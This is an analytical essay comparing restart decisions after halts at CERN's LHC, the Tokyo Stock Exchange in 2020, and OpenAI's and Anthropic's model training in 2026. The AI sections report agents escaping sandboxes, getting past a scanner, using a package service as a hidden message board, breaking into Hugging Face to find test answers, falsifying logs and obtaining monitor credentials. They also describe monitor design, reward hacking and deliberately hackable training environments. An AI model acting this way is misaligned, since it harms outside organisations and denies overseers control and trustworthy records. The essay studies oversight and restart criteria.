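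Repairs and commissioning took until November 2009. During the work, staff found soldering problems in roughly 15 per cent of the high-current joints, too many to repair at once. CERN therefore restarted the collider with a known fault and a limit on energy. *Beam dump and abort gap* describes dumps at 1.2 teraelectronvolts (TeV) in that first run. In spring 2010 CERN brought a new system for monitoring the joints into operation and raised the energy to 3.5 TeV, half the design value.

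Halving the current cuts both the energy in the magnets and the heating of a bad joint to a quarter, so the 3.5 TeV limit reduced the danger from a bad joint. CERN kept that limit until 2012, then raised it to 4 TeV because no circulating beam had quenched a magnet at 3.5 TeV. A quench was one of the events that could make a bad joint dangerous. CERN went above 4 TeV only after repairing the joints in 2013 and 2014.

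### Raising the intensity in steps

CERN also increased the number of protons slowly. In 2010 it began with weak beams and an internal review of the protection systems. It then ran for four weeks with one to two megajoules in the beam, about as much as other accelerators had reached, before an external review. It went above ten megajoules only after that review. The increase took about nine weeks and 11 steps in 2011, and two weeks and seven steps in 2012.

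A smaller group, the restricted Machine Protection Panel, sets the steps. It has one representative from each core protection system. Its role is formally advisory, but CERN's management has accepted its recommendations in almost all cases.

In 2022 the LHC restarted after a three-year shutdown. Over about 30 days, operators increased the number of proton bunches in each beam from between 3 and 12 to 75, 300, 600, 900, 1,200, 1,800 and then 2,400. Each step needed at least three fills and 20 hours of stable collisions. The experts for each system filled in a checklist, which the restricted panel reviewed before allowing the next step (Wiesner, 2022, *Intensity checklists*). Wiesner, Hernalsteens and colleagues (2023) report that the beams reached a record 400 megajoules each that year without visible damage.

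The minutes of CERN's *234th Meeting of the Machine Protection Panel* (2023) record that the steps exposed a significant number of problems that would have weakened the protection. They also record that approval of a checklist typically came 8 to 10 hours after the last fill. Over eight steps, that adds up to about three days, or a tenth of the whole period. Some of this time was probably not lost, because operators could run more fills at the old intensity while they waited.

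For 2023 the panel cut the minimum to two fills and 15 hours. This change and the removal of one step theoretically shortened the increase from 15 days to 10. Chiara Bracco asked whether experts would be available for so many steps. Jorg Wenninger suggested a single checklist for the first two steps to reduce the pressure on the teams. The panel agreed, provided that someone first checked with all the teams concerned that nothing had been overlooked. The minutes record the panel's endorsement of the plan but no vote. This is a weaker audit trail than a count of names, though the minutes do show who raised which concern.

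Shortening the minimum from 20 hours to 15 makes little difference to finding rare faults. A fault that appears on average once in 100 hours has about an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 20 hours and about a 14 per cent chance in 15. The steps are better at finding faults that depend on intensity, and most of those would probably appear in the first few hours at a new level. Removing a step therefore seems riskier than shortening one, because it makes the next increase in intensity larger.

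CERN also adjusts the procedure to the reason for a stop. CERN's *Ramp up at the start of the year* gives shorter sequences for interruptions of more than 48 hours, with extra steps if staff have made major changes to hardware or software. In August 2023 the LHC was about to restart after six weeks without beam, during which staff had changed equipment next to one of the collision points. Wiesner, Hernalsteens and colleagues proposed at least two hours with the first few bunches in *Intensity ramp-up for pp reference run 2023* (2023). The rule after a winter shutdown would have required two fills and 15 hours.

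The 2023 increase led to at least one new automatic check. Software had wrongly applied the calibration of some beam-position monitors, a known problem, so staff added an interlock for it at the 1,800-bunch step (Wiesner, *Intensity ramp-up 2024*, 2024). The 2024 plan kept the minimum of two fills and 15 hours but lowered the 900-bunch step to 800. A preliminary schedule in CERN's *RampUpConditions 2026* still has two fills at 75 bunches and two at 400.

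## The Tokyo Stock Exchange in 2020: a halt with no agreed way to restart

CERN can restart the LHC once its own experts are satisfied, but a stock exchange also depends on outside brokers, whose order records must match its own. On 1 October 2020, a storage device failed at the Tokyo Stock Exchange (TSE), which listed about 3,700 companies. Engineers had the storage working again by 09:26, less than half an hour after trading should have begun. But the exchange stayed closed all day because most brokers could not have taken part in a restart.

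The fullest account is the *Investigation Report* (2020) by four outside directors of Japan Exchange Group (JPX), which owns the TSE. They interviewed managers and inspected the sites, but relied on the two companies' accounts of what happened.

### A backup that did not take over

Fujitsu built the TSE's trading system, arrowhead, which runs on several hundred servers. Many of them used files on a pair of storage devices, and if one device failed, the other was supposed to take over within 30 seconds. At 07:04 a memory card in one device failed, and the other did not take over.

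The backup could take over in two ways. Each device regularly signalled that it was working, and if the signals stopped, the other took over 15 seconds later. A device that detected its own failure could also send a panic message, which made the other take over at once. The TSE had switched off the immediate takeover because Fujitsu's manual indicated that the slower one would still work. That was true of older models, but in newer ones with this setting, a panic message that arrived before the signals stopped prevented the slower takeover, and nobody had corrected the manual.

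The TSE and Fujitsu had tested the takeover before the latest version of arrowhead went live in November 2019, by cutting the signals between the devices. The backup passed because this test did not involve a panic message. As at Tyler, the testers had not reproduced the conditions in which the fault appeared.

The screens that staff used to halt trading also needed files on the failed storage, as did the emergency command for halting trading when the screens didn't work. This was a common-cause failure, like that of the LHC's two trigger cards, which shared one power supply, but here it disabled every normal way of stopping.

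Meanwhile, the exchange had started accepting orders at 08:00 as usual. Managers still expected to be able to halt trading in the normal way, and brokers had asked after an outage in 2012 to be allowed to send orders during a halt. At 08:36 the exchange announced that trading would not open. At 08:54, with no better method available, staff cut the network connection between arrowhead and the brokers.

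But arrowhead kept running. At 09:00 it matched the orders it already held, and for about a minute it sent data on the resulting trades to market data users. The exchange declared the trades invalid at 09:11. At 09:26, after several failed attempts, engineers forced the backup to take over.

### Why a reboot was not enough

Suppose a customer had ordered 1,000 shares at 08:10. The broker passed the order to the exchange and recorded it as sent. At 09:00 arrowhead matched the order with a seller, but could not notify the broker because staff had cut the connection.

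If staff had simply reconnected the brokers, arrowhead would have sent that notice. The broker's system might then have recorded a purchase that the exchange had declared invalid, and reduced the customer's available cash. The customer might have tried to sell the shares. The invalid trades would also have changed the day's starting prices.

A reboot would have deleted the order and the trade and restored the morning's prices, but the broker's system would still have shown the order as sent. Brokers' systems normally let them resend an order only after the exchange sends a message that it has expired, and the reboot would have produced no such message. Unless the broker found a way round this, the customer would have believed they had an order in the market when they did not.

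The exchange preferred a reboot and asked brokers and software vendors whether they could cope with one. The brokers who said they could resend their orders accounted for only about 38 per cent of trading value, and all of them were overseas firms. The online brokers it asked said they couldn't. A vendor that supplied many smaller brokers had never tested such a restart and did not know whether it could cope. The TSE had not tested one either, even on its test system.

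At 11:00, JPX's chief executive, Akira Kiyota, and the TSE's president, Koichiro Miyahara, attended an emergency meeting of the risk management committee. Miyahara then decided to keep the market closed, and the exchange announced this at 11:45.

Under the exchange's contingency plan, his managers considered a halt if brokers with more than half of trading value could not trade. (The figure had been about 20 per cent in an earlier plan (Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2004).) The plan had no separate criteria for resuming after a failure like this, so they used the halt threshold as a restart criterion. About 62 per cent of the market could not take part, which clearly ruled out a restart. However, the brokers had never agreed on what they would have to do to be ready.

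Earlier outages suggest that this preparation mattered more than the hardware. On 1 November 2005 a fault stopped brokers from entering any orders at the TSE, but trading began at 13:30 the same day, as Tokyo Stock Exchange reported two weeks later. After outages in 2011 and 2015 respectively, the London and New York exchanges cleared their orders and reopened within about four hours (Tokyo Stock Exchange, 2020). The outside directors thought Tokyo might also have reopened the same day in 2020 if it had agreed on a procedure with brokers and tested it.

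### The harm done by staying closed

A closed exchange also harms people who had no part in the decision, whereas a reactor that stays shut mainly costs its owner money. Jiji Press put the lost trading opportunities at more than 2 trillion yen. A woman in Kawagoe had planned to sell shares on 1 October. The next day, news broke that President Trump had COVID-19, and her shares fell below the price she had paid. A man who had bought shares in a company about to leave the exchange, hoping for a late jump in price, lost one of his last days to sell.

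The 2 trillion yen is the value of trades that did not happen, so it overstates the loss. Many investors could trade a day later, and whoever would have bought the woman's shares avoided the fall in price. But people who needed to sell that day were still harmed. Arab News reported that exchanges elsewhere in Japan that used the TSE's system also had to close.

Reopening with 38 per cent of the market probably would not have helped the woman in Kawagoe. She traded through online brokers, and the ones the exchange had asked could not resend orders. Overseas firms might have moved the price while her order was missing. The exchange gave much the same reason for staying closed, and I think it is the strongest one.

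### What the exchange and its brokers agreed

The TSE set up a council of brokers, investors and system vendors, with Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) as an observer. Jiji Press reported that the council's interim report in December 2020 committed the exchange to reopening on the day of a failure, even briefly, and to cancelling orders if necessary. The new rules took effect on 26 April 2021. According to The Japan Times (2021), the exchange could now resume trading without waiting for all of the roughly 90 securities firms linked to its system.

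The numbers below come from Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Contingency Plan with Regard to Trading in the TSE Market* (2021), and the information on the treatment of orders comes from Japan Exchange Group's *Trading resumption through a system reboot*.

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| Share of the market | The exchange considers whether the brokers that cannot trade account for more than about 50 per cent of past trading value. |
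| Retail investors | It also considers whether the brokers that are ready handle more than about 30 per cent of retail trading value, and whether at least five of them take retail orders. |
| Time | After announcing when trading will resume, it allows at least 15 minutes for entering orders and at least 15 minutes for trading. |
| Orders | A reboot cancels them. Brokers resend them unless they have agreed otherwise with the customer. |
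| Completed trades | Trades stand if arrowhead processed them normally before the halt. |
| Prices | Trading resumes from the morning's base price, not the last price before the halt. |

The 50 per cent figure counts the people who will use the system, not those who decide about it, so it differs from a quorum. The retail figures make the restart criterion stricter than the halt threshold. If brokers with 65 per cent of all trading were ready but only three of them took retail orders, the market might stay closed despite having enough volume. The exchange weighs all these figures as factors and can depart from them when they don't fit the failure.

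Orders are harder to handle if the failure happens after trading has started. A customer who ordered 1,000 shares and received 400 before the halt keeps the 400. The exchange cancels the rest, and the broker sends a new order for 600 and has to link it to the original. A reboot can also remove limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares). If a share had fallen far enough to trigger those limits, the system returns it to its state before the trigger. The exchange accepts this and imposes other, cruder limits on short-selling orders while it takes orders after the reboot.

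### Counting back from the close

At the council's last meeting, one participant said that a reboot took two and a half hours, according to the Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Council for Recurrence Prevention Measures Summary of 3rd Meeting* (2021). The market closed at 15:00 at the time, so the system had to be ready by 14:30 to leave 15 minutes for entering orders and 15 for trading. Staff therefore had to start the reboot by noon for trading to resume that day.

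If a reboot took as long in October 2020, one started at 09:26 would have finished at 11:56, in time for brokers to enter orders for the afternoon session at 12:30. When the exchange announced its decision at 11:45, only 15 minutes remained before the latest possible start for a reboot. Rebooting while staff were still asking brokers would have avoided most of the delay, but it would have deleted the orders before anyone knew who could resend them. In October 2021 Tokyo Stock Exchange published plans for longer trading hours, which would also allow a reboot to start later.

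If brokers had given the same answers, though, the exchange would probably have stayed closed under the new rules too. Brokers with 62 per cent of trading value were not ready, and the overseas firms that were ready would probably have failed both retail tests. The rules can change the outcome only if more brokers learn to resend their orders. Tokyo Stock Exchange's *Specialist Working Group for Recurrence Prevention Measures Summary of 5th Meeting* (2021) reports that participants in January 2021 expected restarts by reboot to remain difficult until the supporting systems and tests were complete.

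The exchange therefore planned regular drills with brokers, though one council participant warned that the drills could become "a mere shell" as staff changed. Drills also provide evidence of a broker's readiness that does not depend on its word. During an outage, the exchange asks the person responsible for trading at each broker whether the firm can take part. A broker that isn't ready may prefer the whole market to stay closed, because its customers will complain if everyone else can trade.

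Participants disagreed about the 15-minute minimum. Some doubted that so short a session would produce fair prices, while an institutional investor thought it could manage. When someone asked which body would decide to suspend or resume trading, another participant answered that the exchange would have to determine this, since unexpected events were inevitable. That answer seems weak, because the exchange can name the person who decides, and a deputy, without foreseeing every failure.

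### Who took responsibility

The FSA issued orders to both companies. In its order to the TSE, reproduced in Markets Media's *Japan Exchange Group Issued Business Improvement Orders*, the FSA criticised the exchange for the original failure and for failing to resume trading that day. It found that this had seriously undermined investors' confidence, and told the exchange to clarify who was responsible and report regularly on its progress.

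Miyahara resigned from all his posts on 30 November 2020, and Kiyota took a temporary 50 per cent pay cut, according to FX News Group's *JPX Director resigns, execs accept pay cuts following recent system failure* (2020). The outside directors' report, dated the same day, described Miyahara's decision to stay closed as reasonable. Their main criticism was that the exchange was unprepared. For example, its emergency halt relied on the storage that had failed, and it had no restart procedure.

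The four directors held Fujitsu heavily responsible for the error in the manual, but thought the TSE should have demanded a test of the setting it used. One of the directors was chairman of NEC, a competitor of Fujitsu, so it would have been better for someone else to judge Fujitsu's responsibility. The TSE's senior technology executive, Ryusuke Yokoyama, said the exchange should bear responsibility and ruled out claiming damages from Fujitsu.

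Miyahara's resignation may make future presidents more reluctant to keep the market closed. Agreed criteria give them some protection, because they can point to numbers that brokers knew beforehand.

### Reopening rules elsewhere

In *Trading Venue Outages* (2023), members of the Federation of European Securities Exchanges (FESE) promised to update their market status at least every 30 minutes during an outage, give at least 15 minutes' notice before reopening so that brokers could check their orders, and hold a pre-opening phase of at least 10 minutes. These are industry commitments, not law. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, published an opinion the same year on how national regulators should expect trading venues to handle outages.

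In the United States, Regulation SCI requires exchanges to have recovery plans designed to resume trading by the next business day after a wide-scale disruption, and to test those plans with selected members at least once a year. Compulsory tests address Tokyo's main problem more directly than a 15-minute notice period does, because notice doesn't help a broker whose software cannot resend an order.

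It is unclear whether the TSE has used its restart rules in a real outage. Japan Exchange Group's *Contingency Plan* page gives 5 November 2024 as the latest revision date.

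## OpenAI's pauses and restarts of model training in 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, halted some of its most advanced models three times in 2026. No public account suggests that anyone outside the company had to agree to the restarts, whereas the Tokyo exchange could not reopen until enough outside brokers were ready.

These models work as agents that write and run code and use other software to complete a task, and they may work for hours or days. OpenAI runs them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what they can reach. Each halt came after models got around that isolation.

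| What OpenAI halted | Cause | What resumed | When OpenAI disclosed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a long-running model | The model bypassed sandbox restrictions | Limited access, several weeks before 20 July | 20 July |
| Research use of models with tools, then some training | Agents broke into another company, Hugging Face | Work resumed piece by piece; the largest training run restarted on 28 August | 18 August and 1 September |
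| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Training and internal use, on 1 October | 23 October |

OpenAI named no approver when it announced these restarts, and it gave no quorum or count of votes.

### The long-running model

In spring 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

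In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and report the result only on Slack, a messaging service. But the test's public instructions told participants to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up on posting there, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its result. In another task, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions and got past a scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

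OpenAI paused access to the model. Staff trained it to remember its instructions better during long tasks. They also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

Staff then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and staff judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. OpenAI concluded that limited access could resume. It did not publish the date of the pause, the number of replays, the share of actions caught or what result it would have considered a failure.

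Replaying real incidents is a good test, similar to what Fritz Hager did when he retyped the prescription at Tyler. But OpenAI acknowledged that the model did not always misbehave in the same way on a replay, so a replay that turns up no problem may show only that the model did nothing wrong that time. A small set of incidents is also weak evidence about rare misses, just as 35 clean trips were weak evidence about rare faults in Salem's breakers.

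The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model's commands had stopped responding, and it issued another that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other computers without good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not explain whether staff rated these cases by what happened or by what could have happened. "Low-severity" may be fair if they considered what could have happened, but ratings based only on what happened partly measure luck.

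When the monitor pauses a session, the user can resume it after deciding that the alarm was false. As with the Therac-25's "P" key, the person who wants the work finished can clear the pause. But unlike the operator at Tyler, the user has a record of the model's actions to inspect.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention since access had resumed. The same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests, which its monitors had not covered, had broken into Hugging Face.

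### The restart of 7 July

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. The tests that led to the break-in used ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from Artifactory, an internet-connected package service that OpenAI hosted. They learned to use it to leave each other messages and to reach outside sites.

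OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, shows that people noticed parts of it early. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

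On 4 July the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it with the known route blocked. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet by another route.

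This was also a restart decision, though OpenAI has not published who made it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. As at Salem, earlier warnings had not reached the people deciding on the restart.

The repair seems to have closed the route that responders had found. Fixing the known fault was enough for Salem's breakers, where a sound replacement removed it. But agents that lose one route to the internet may search for another, so a restart criterion for them has to require that no agent can get out by any route, as well as that the particular fault is fixed. That is much harder to show, and three failed attempts are far from sufficient evidence.

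### Stopping everything

Between 10 and 13 July, agents used credentials they had found exposed online to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They were looking for material that would help them pass ExploitGym. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

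The test's design was therefore part of the cause, and better isolation alone would not fix it. OpenAI says it is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. The next day they blocked the test entirely. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July OpenAI shut down another version from that family, which it had identified only after those reports.

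The halt took ten days to complete. The Tokyo exchange had a similar problem on a smaller scale, when its system kept matching orders after staff had cut off the brokers. A review group would do well to confirm that everything has stopped before it considers a restart, because a system that is still running can keep doing damage and changing the evidence. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

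### Work resumes piece by piece

Right after the incident, OpenAI also paused a wider group of workloads (its term for separate jobs, such as a training run or a test). The pause covered its most advanced models wherever they could run code in the research clusters or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

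The technical report adds that a workload could return only with restrictions on its environment, network access and prompts, along with monitoring and review. It does not identify the reviewers or specify what a workload had to demonstrate.

Clearing workloads one at a time lets harmless research continue while riskier work waits. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) into the new environments first, which is sensible because the company needed that research to judge the rest. But the July break-in depended on a service that many workloads shared, and reviewers who look at each workload separately can miss a danger that comes from their combination. OpenAI partly addressed this by removing Artifactory from the environment and cutting back other shared services.

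### The largest training run

On 7 August OpenAI gave a second reason for caution, saying it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity ability in its framework. Models at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In RL, a model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted towards higher scores. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The company did not say when the two weeks began or ended. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing while the largest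 planned RL run stayed on hold.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI did not publish a threshold for meeting the requirements or a record of how the run had met them.

In August OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment before it went ahead. *Path to Astra* includes some, but OpenAI presents it as support for releasing Astra and doesn't connect it with the restart. Staff took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra went after them in none.

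This is a large difference, but the run that restarted was meant to train future versions of Astra, and RL changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI had seen the rate of serious unauthorised communication between agents rise sharply during one training run behind the model that led the Hugging Face break-in. A good result at the start of a run is therefore weak evidence about the model at the end. A clearance for training should probably expire after a set amount of training, so that staff have to repeat the tests before continuing. OpenAI has made a related promise to set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during training.

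Evidence from smaller runs has a similar limit. The agents that drove the break-in used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning, in some cases far more than OpenAI's products allow. A small test with less reasoning might not have produced the behaviour. CERN's engineers raise the LHC's intensity in steps partly because some faults appear only at high intensity, and training runs may need to be scaled up in steps for the same reason.

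It is also unclear who had authority to restart the run. On 26 August, two days before the restart, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who could "stop a run or approve restarting it". Its technical report from the same day listed "approving restoration" among the decisions it still had to assign. OpenAI may have assigned that decision within those two days, but it did not announce doing so.

### The 30-minute rule

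OpenAI's rules for stopping a run are more specific. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

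This rule puts the burden of proof where Thiokol's engineers would have wanted it in 1986, because uncertainty is enough to stop the run, without proof that a disaster is coming. It might also have changed the outcome on 27 June, when responders attributed the activity behind a true alert to a test and let the test continue. A tired team could still decide that "it's only ExploitGym" makes an alert false, so the rule needs to define a false alert. A reasonable definition would be an alert for activity that did not happen or that someone had authorised beforehand.

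An agent can also do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a file to Hugging Face at 04:35 UTC and obtained internal data three minutes later. By 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, live credentials were on the message board. If the alert and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, agents would have an hour to act. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test when nobody answers the page, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

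OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, leaving ample time to respond. However, the company used hindsight from the incident to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour in old records. If the monitor now in use includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new kind of behaviour.

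In its published rule, OpenAI does not explain whether all three teams must agree that an alert is false or whether one can decide for the others. If all must agree, separation of duties is strong, because the safety and security teams can each force a pause by remaining unconvinced. There is hardly any separation if the research team, which has the strongest interest in continuing the run, can dismiss an alert alone. The rule also doesn't cover who may lift a pause.

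Monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting it. At that rate, a workload that uses 1,000 hours of computer time for inference would need about 200 more for monitoring. The percentage applies only to the inference being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

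Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which did not include the ExploitGym tests. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluation with tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring for all inference with tools. Because the cost of monitoring grows with use, teams will have a lasting reason to ask for exemptions. A restart clearance could guard against this by making monitoring a condition, so that switching it off ends the clearance.

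### When reviewers cannot trust the log

In OpenAI's case, investigators found that agents had tried to falsify some records of their own work. The system under review may therefore have shaped a record in order to pass the review, a problem the earlier cases did not have. Salem's printout was accurate, but its readers missed the clue. The Therac-25's screen was wrong because its detectors could not measure such a high dose.

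Extra reviewers add little protection if they all read the same altered log, an example of common-cause failure. A review group therefore has to ask first who or what could have changed each record. Agents that could write to a log may have an interest in what it shows, so the absence of anything suspicious in it should count for little.

Records from another organisation are much better evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had identified. This was an independent check, because the two companies had reached the same conclusion from separate records.

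Reviewers can also compare a model's written reasoning with the log, since OpenAI found that the models were highly explicit in their reasoning about their attempts to deceive. This works only while models keep writing down their plans, and they might learn to leave them out if training penalized the wording of their reasoning.

A review group may need to check even security tools before relying on their records. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline does not indicate that the agents used them to change anything, but a review group would want to know what the credentials allowed.

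The amount of data makes all this harder. The outside researchers who studied the incident had to rely heavily on AI agents to digest it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If every member of a review group reads a summary from the same model, the same mistakes can mislead them all. Reviewers can check the summary against raw records chosen at random. If they read 300 and none contradicts the summary, the true share of contradictory records is probably below 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of a million records is 10,000, and one might be enough to change the decision. Reviewers should therefore also search the records from around the times of known alerts.

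### The September escape

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed live internet access for its most advanced models during training. It built an "offline world" of saved web pages so they could still practise browsing. On 20 September a model found a way out through a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models.

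Some news reports give the wrong date for the escape. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September, but OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September. OpenAI also said the pause lasted 11 days, which fits a halt on 20 September and a restart on 1 October.

During those 11 days OpenAI used its models to attack its own defences, a practice called red-teaming. Teams of agents running on its most capable cybersecurity models searched the research environments for weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the results, in which agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the set-up of OpenAI's own services. They used these to escape from sandboxes, move between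 systems, reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart.

OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and reported the software flaws to the programs' maintainers. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Its developers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. On 1 October OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

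This was far better evidence than the three failed connections of 6 July. The testers had tried hard to get out and succeeded several times, which shows that the test could detect real weaknesses.

According to the statement in The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that the tests turned up no way out that was both trivial to use and hidden from the company's monitors. Agents did find ways out, so OpenAI is claiming that each one was either harder to use or visible to the monitors. OpenAI did not publish this standard before the tests, so outsiders cannot tell whether it set the restart criterion in advance or described the results afterwards in the most favourable terms that were true.

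A list of repaired flaws also doesn't show how many remain. Reviewers could estimate this roughly by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 12, with 6 on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 10, so it probably finds about 60 per cent of all flaws, which puts the total at around 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about 4. If both teams use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws and the estimate will be too low. This error matters less than usual while the model in training is similar to the testers' model, since it would probably overlook the same flaws, but it matters more once training has made that model better than the testers' model.

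OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous red-teaming, which is now part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether training can proceed. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that, as a condition of the restart, training will stay offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The company didn't explain what improvement would be enough.

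### What outsiders could verify

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate the safety of AI systems, had reviewed OpenAI's internal safeguards in a pilot earlier in 2026. On 22 October they reported several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

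Their statement concerns the flaws found in their own review, not those that OpenAI's agents found before the October restart. It is still relevant to the restart, because OpenAI's conclusion from the red-teaming depends partly on its monitors noticing an escape. If the flaw that hid agents' actions affected the same monitors, an outside check of the repair would have been valuable before 1 October. OpenAI's assurance also covers only production safeguards, so it is unclear what happened to any flaws that affected only research systems.

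OpenAI did not say who approved the restart in its statement of 23 October. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The restart may have followed this process, but OpenAI has not published a recommendation, a signature or a dissent from any of the three halts.

The announcement came 22 days after training resumed. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Those organisations would bear some of the harm from another escape, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI consulted them before the restart.

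## Anthropic's freeze and re-certification of training environments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent about a month of spring 2026 repairing the tasks it trains them on. It imposed the freeze in April because staff were building training tasks faster than anyone could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded cheating. OpenAI's halts that year, by contrast, followed escapes from sandboxes. Most of the public detail about Anthropic's freeze comes from its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August.

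### How a flawed task teaches cheating

An RL environment is a task with a rule for scoring it, plus whatever files and tools the model may use. For example, an environment might give the model a program with a bug and award a point if the program then passes a set of tests. If the model can edit the tests, it can earn the point without fixing the bug. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Training makes cheating more frequent. Suppose honest attempts pass 20 per cent of the time, a cheat always passes, and the model cheats once in 100 attempts. If each pass earns one point, that single cheat earns nearly 5 per cent of the points. If each round of training makes the model repeat its attempts in proportion to the points they earned, the odds of cheating rise fivefold every round, and after four rounds the model cheats about 86 per cent of the time. Real training is messier, but the problem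 is worse on tasks with no honest solution, because only cheating earns points there.

The habit can also spread beyond the task where a model learned it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where earlier models had cheated or its reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

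Because the comparison is with the earlier version of the same model, the environments are the likely cause. But all 80 environments were hackable, whereas an ordinary run mixes sound tasks with flawed ones, so the experiment doesn't show how many flawed tasks a run can contain before the model becomes dangerous.

### Going back three days

In February, Anthropic noticed reward hacking in the RL run for Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from three days earlier, changed the training environments, and resumed training.

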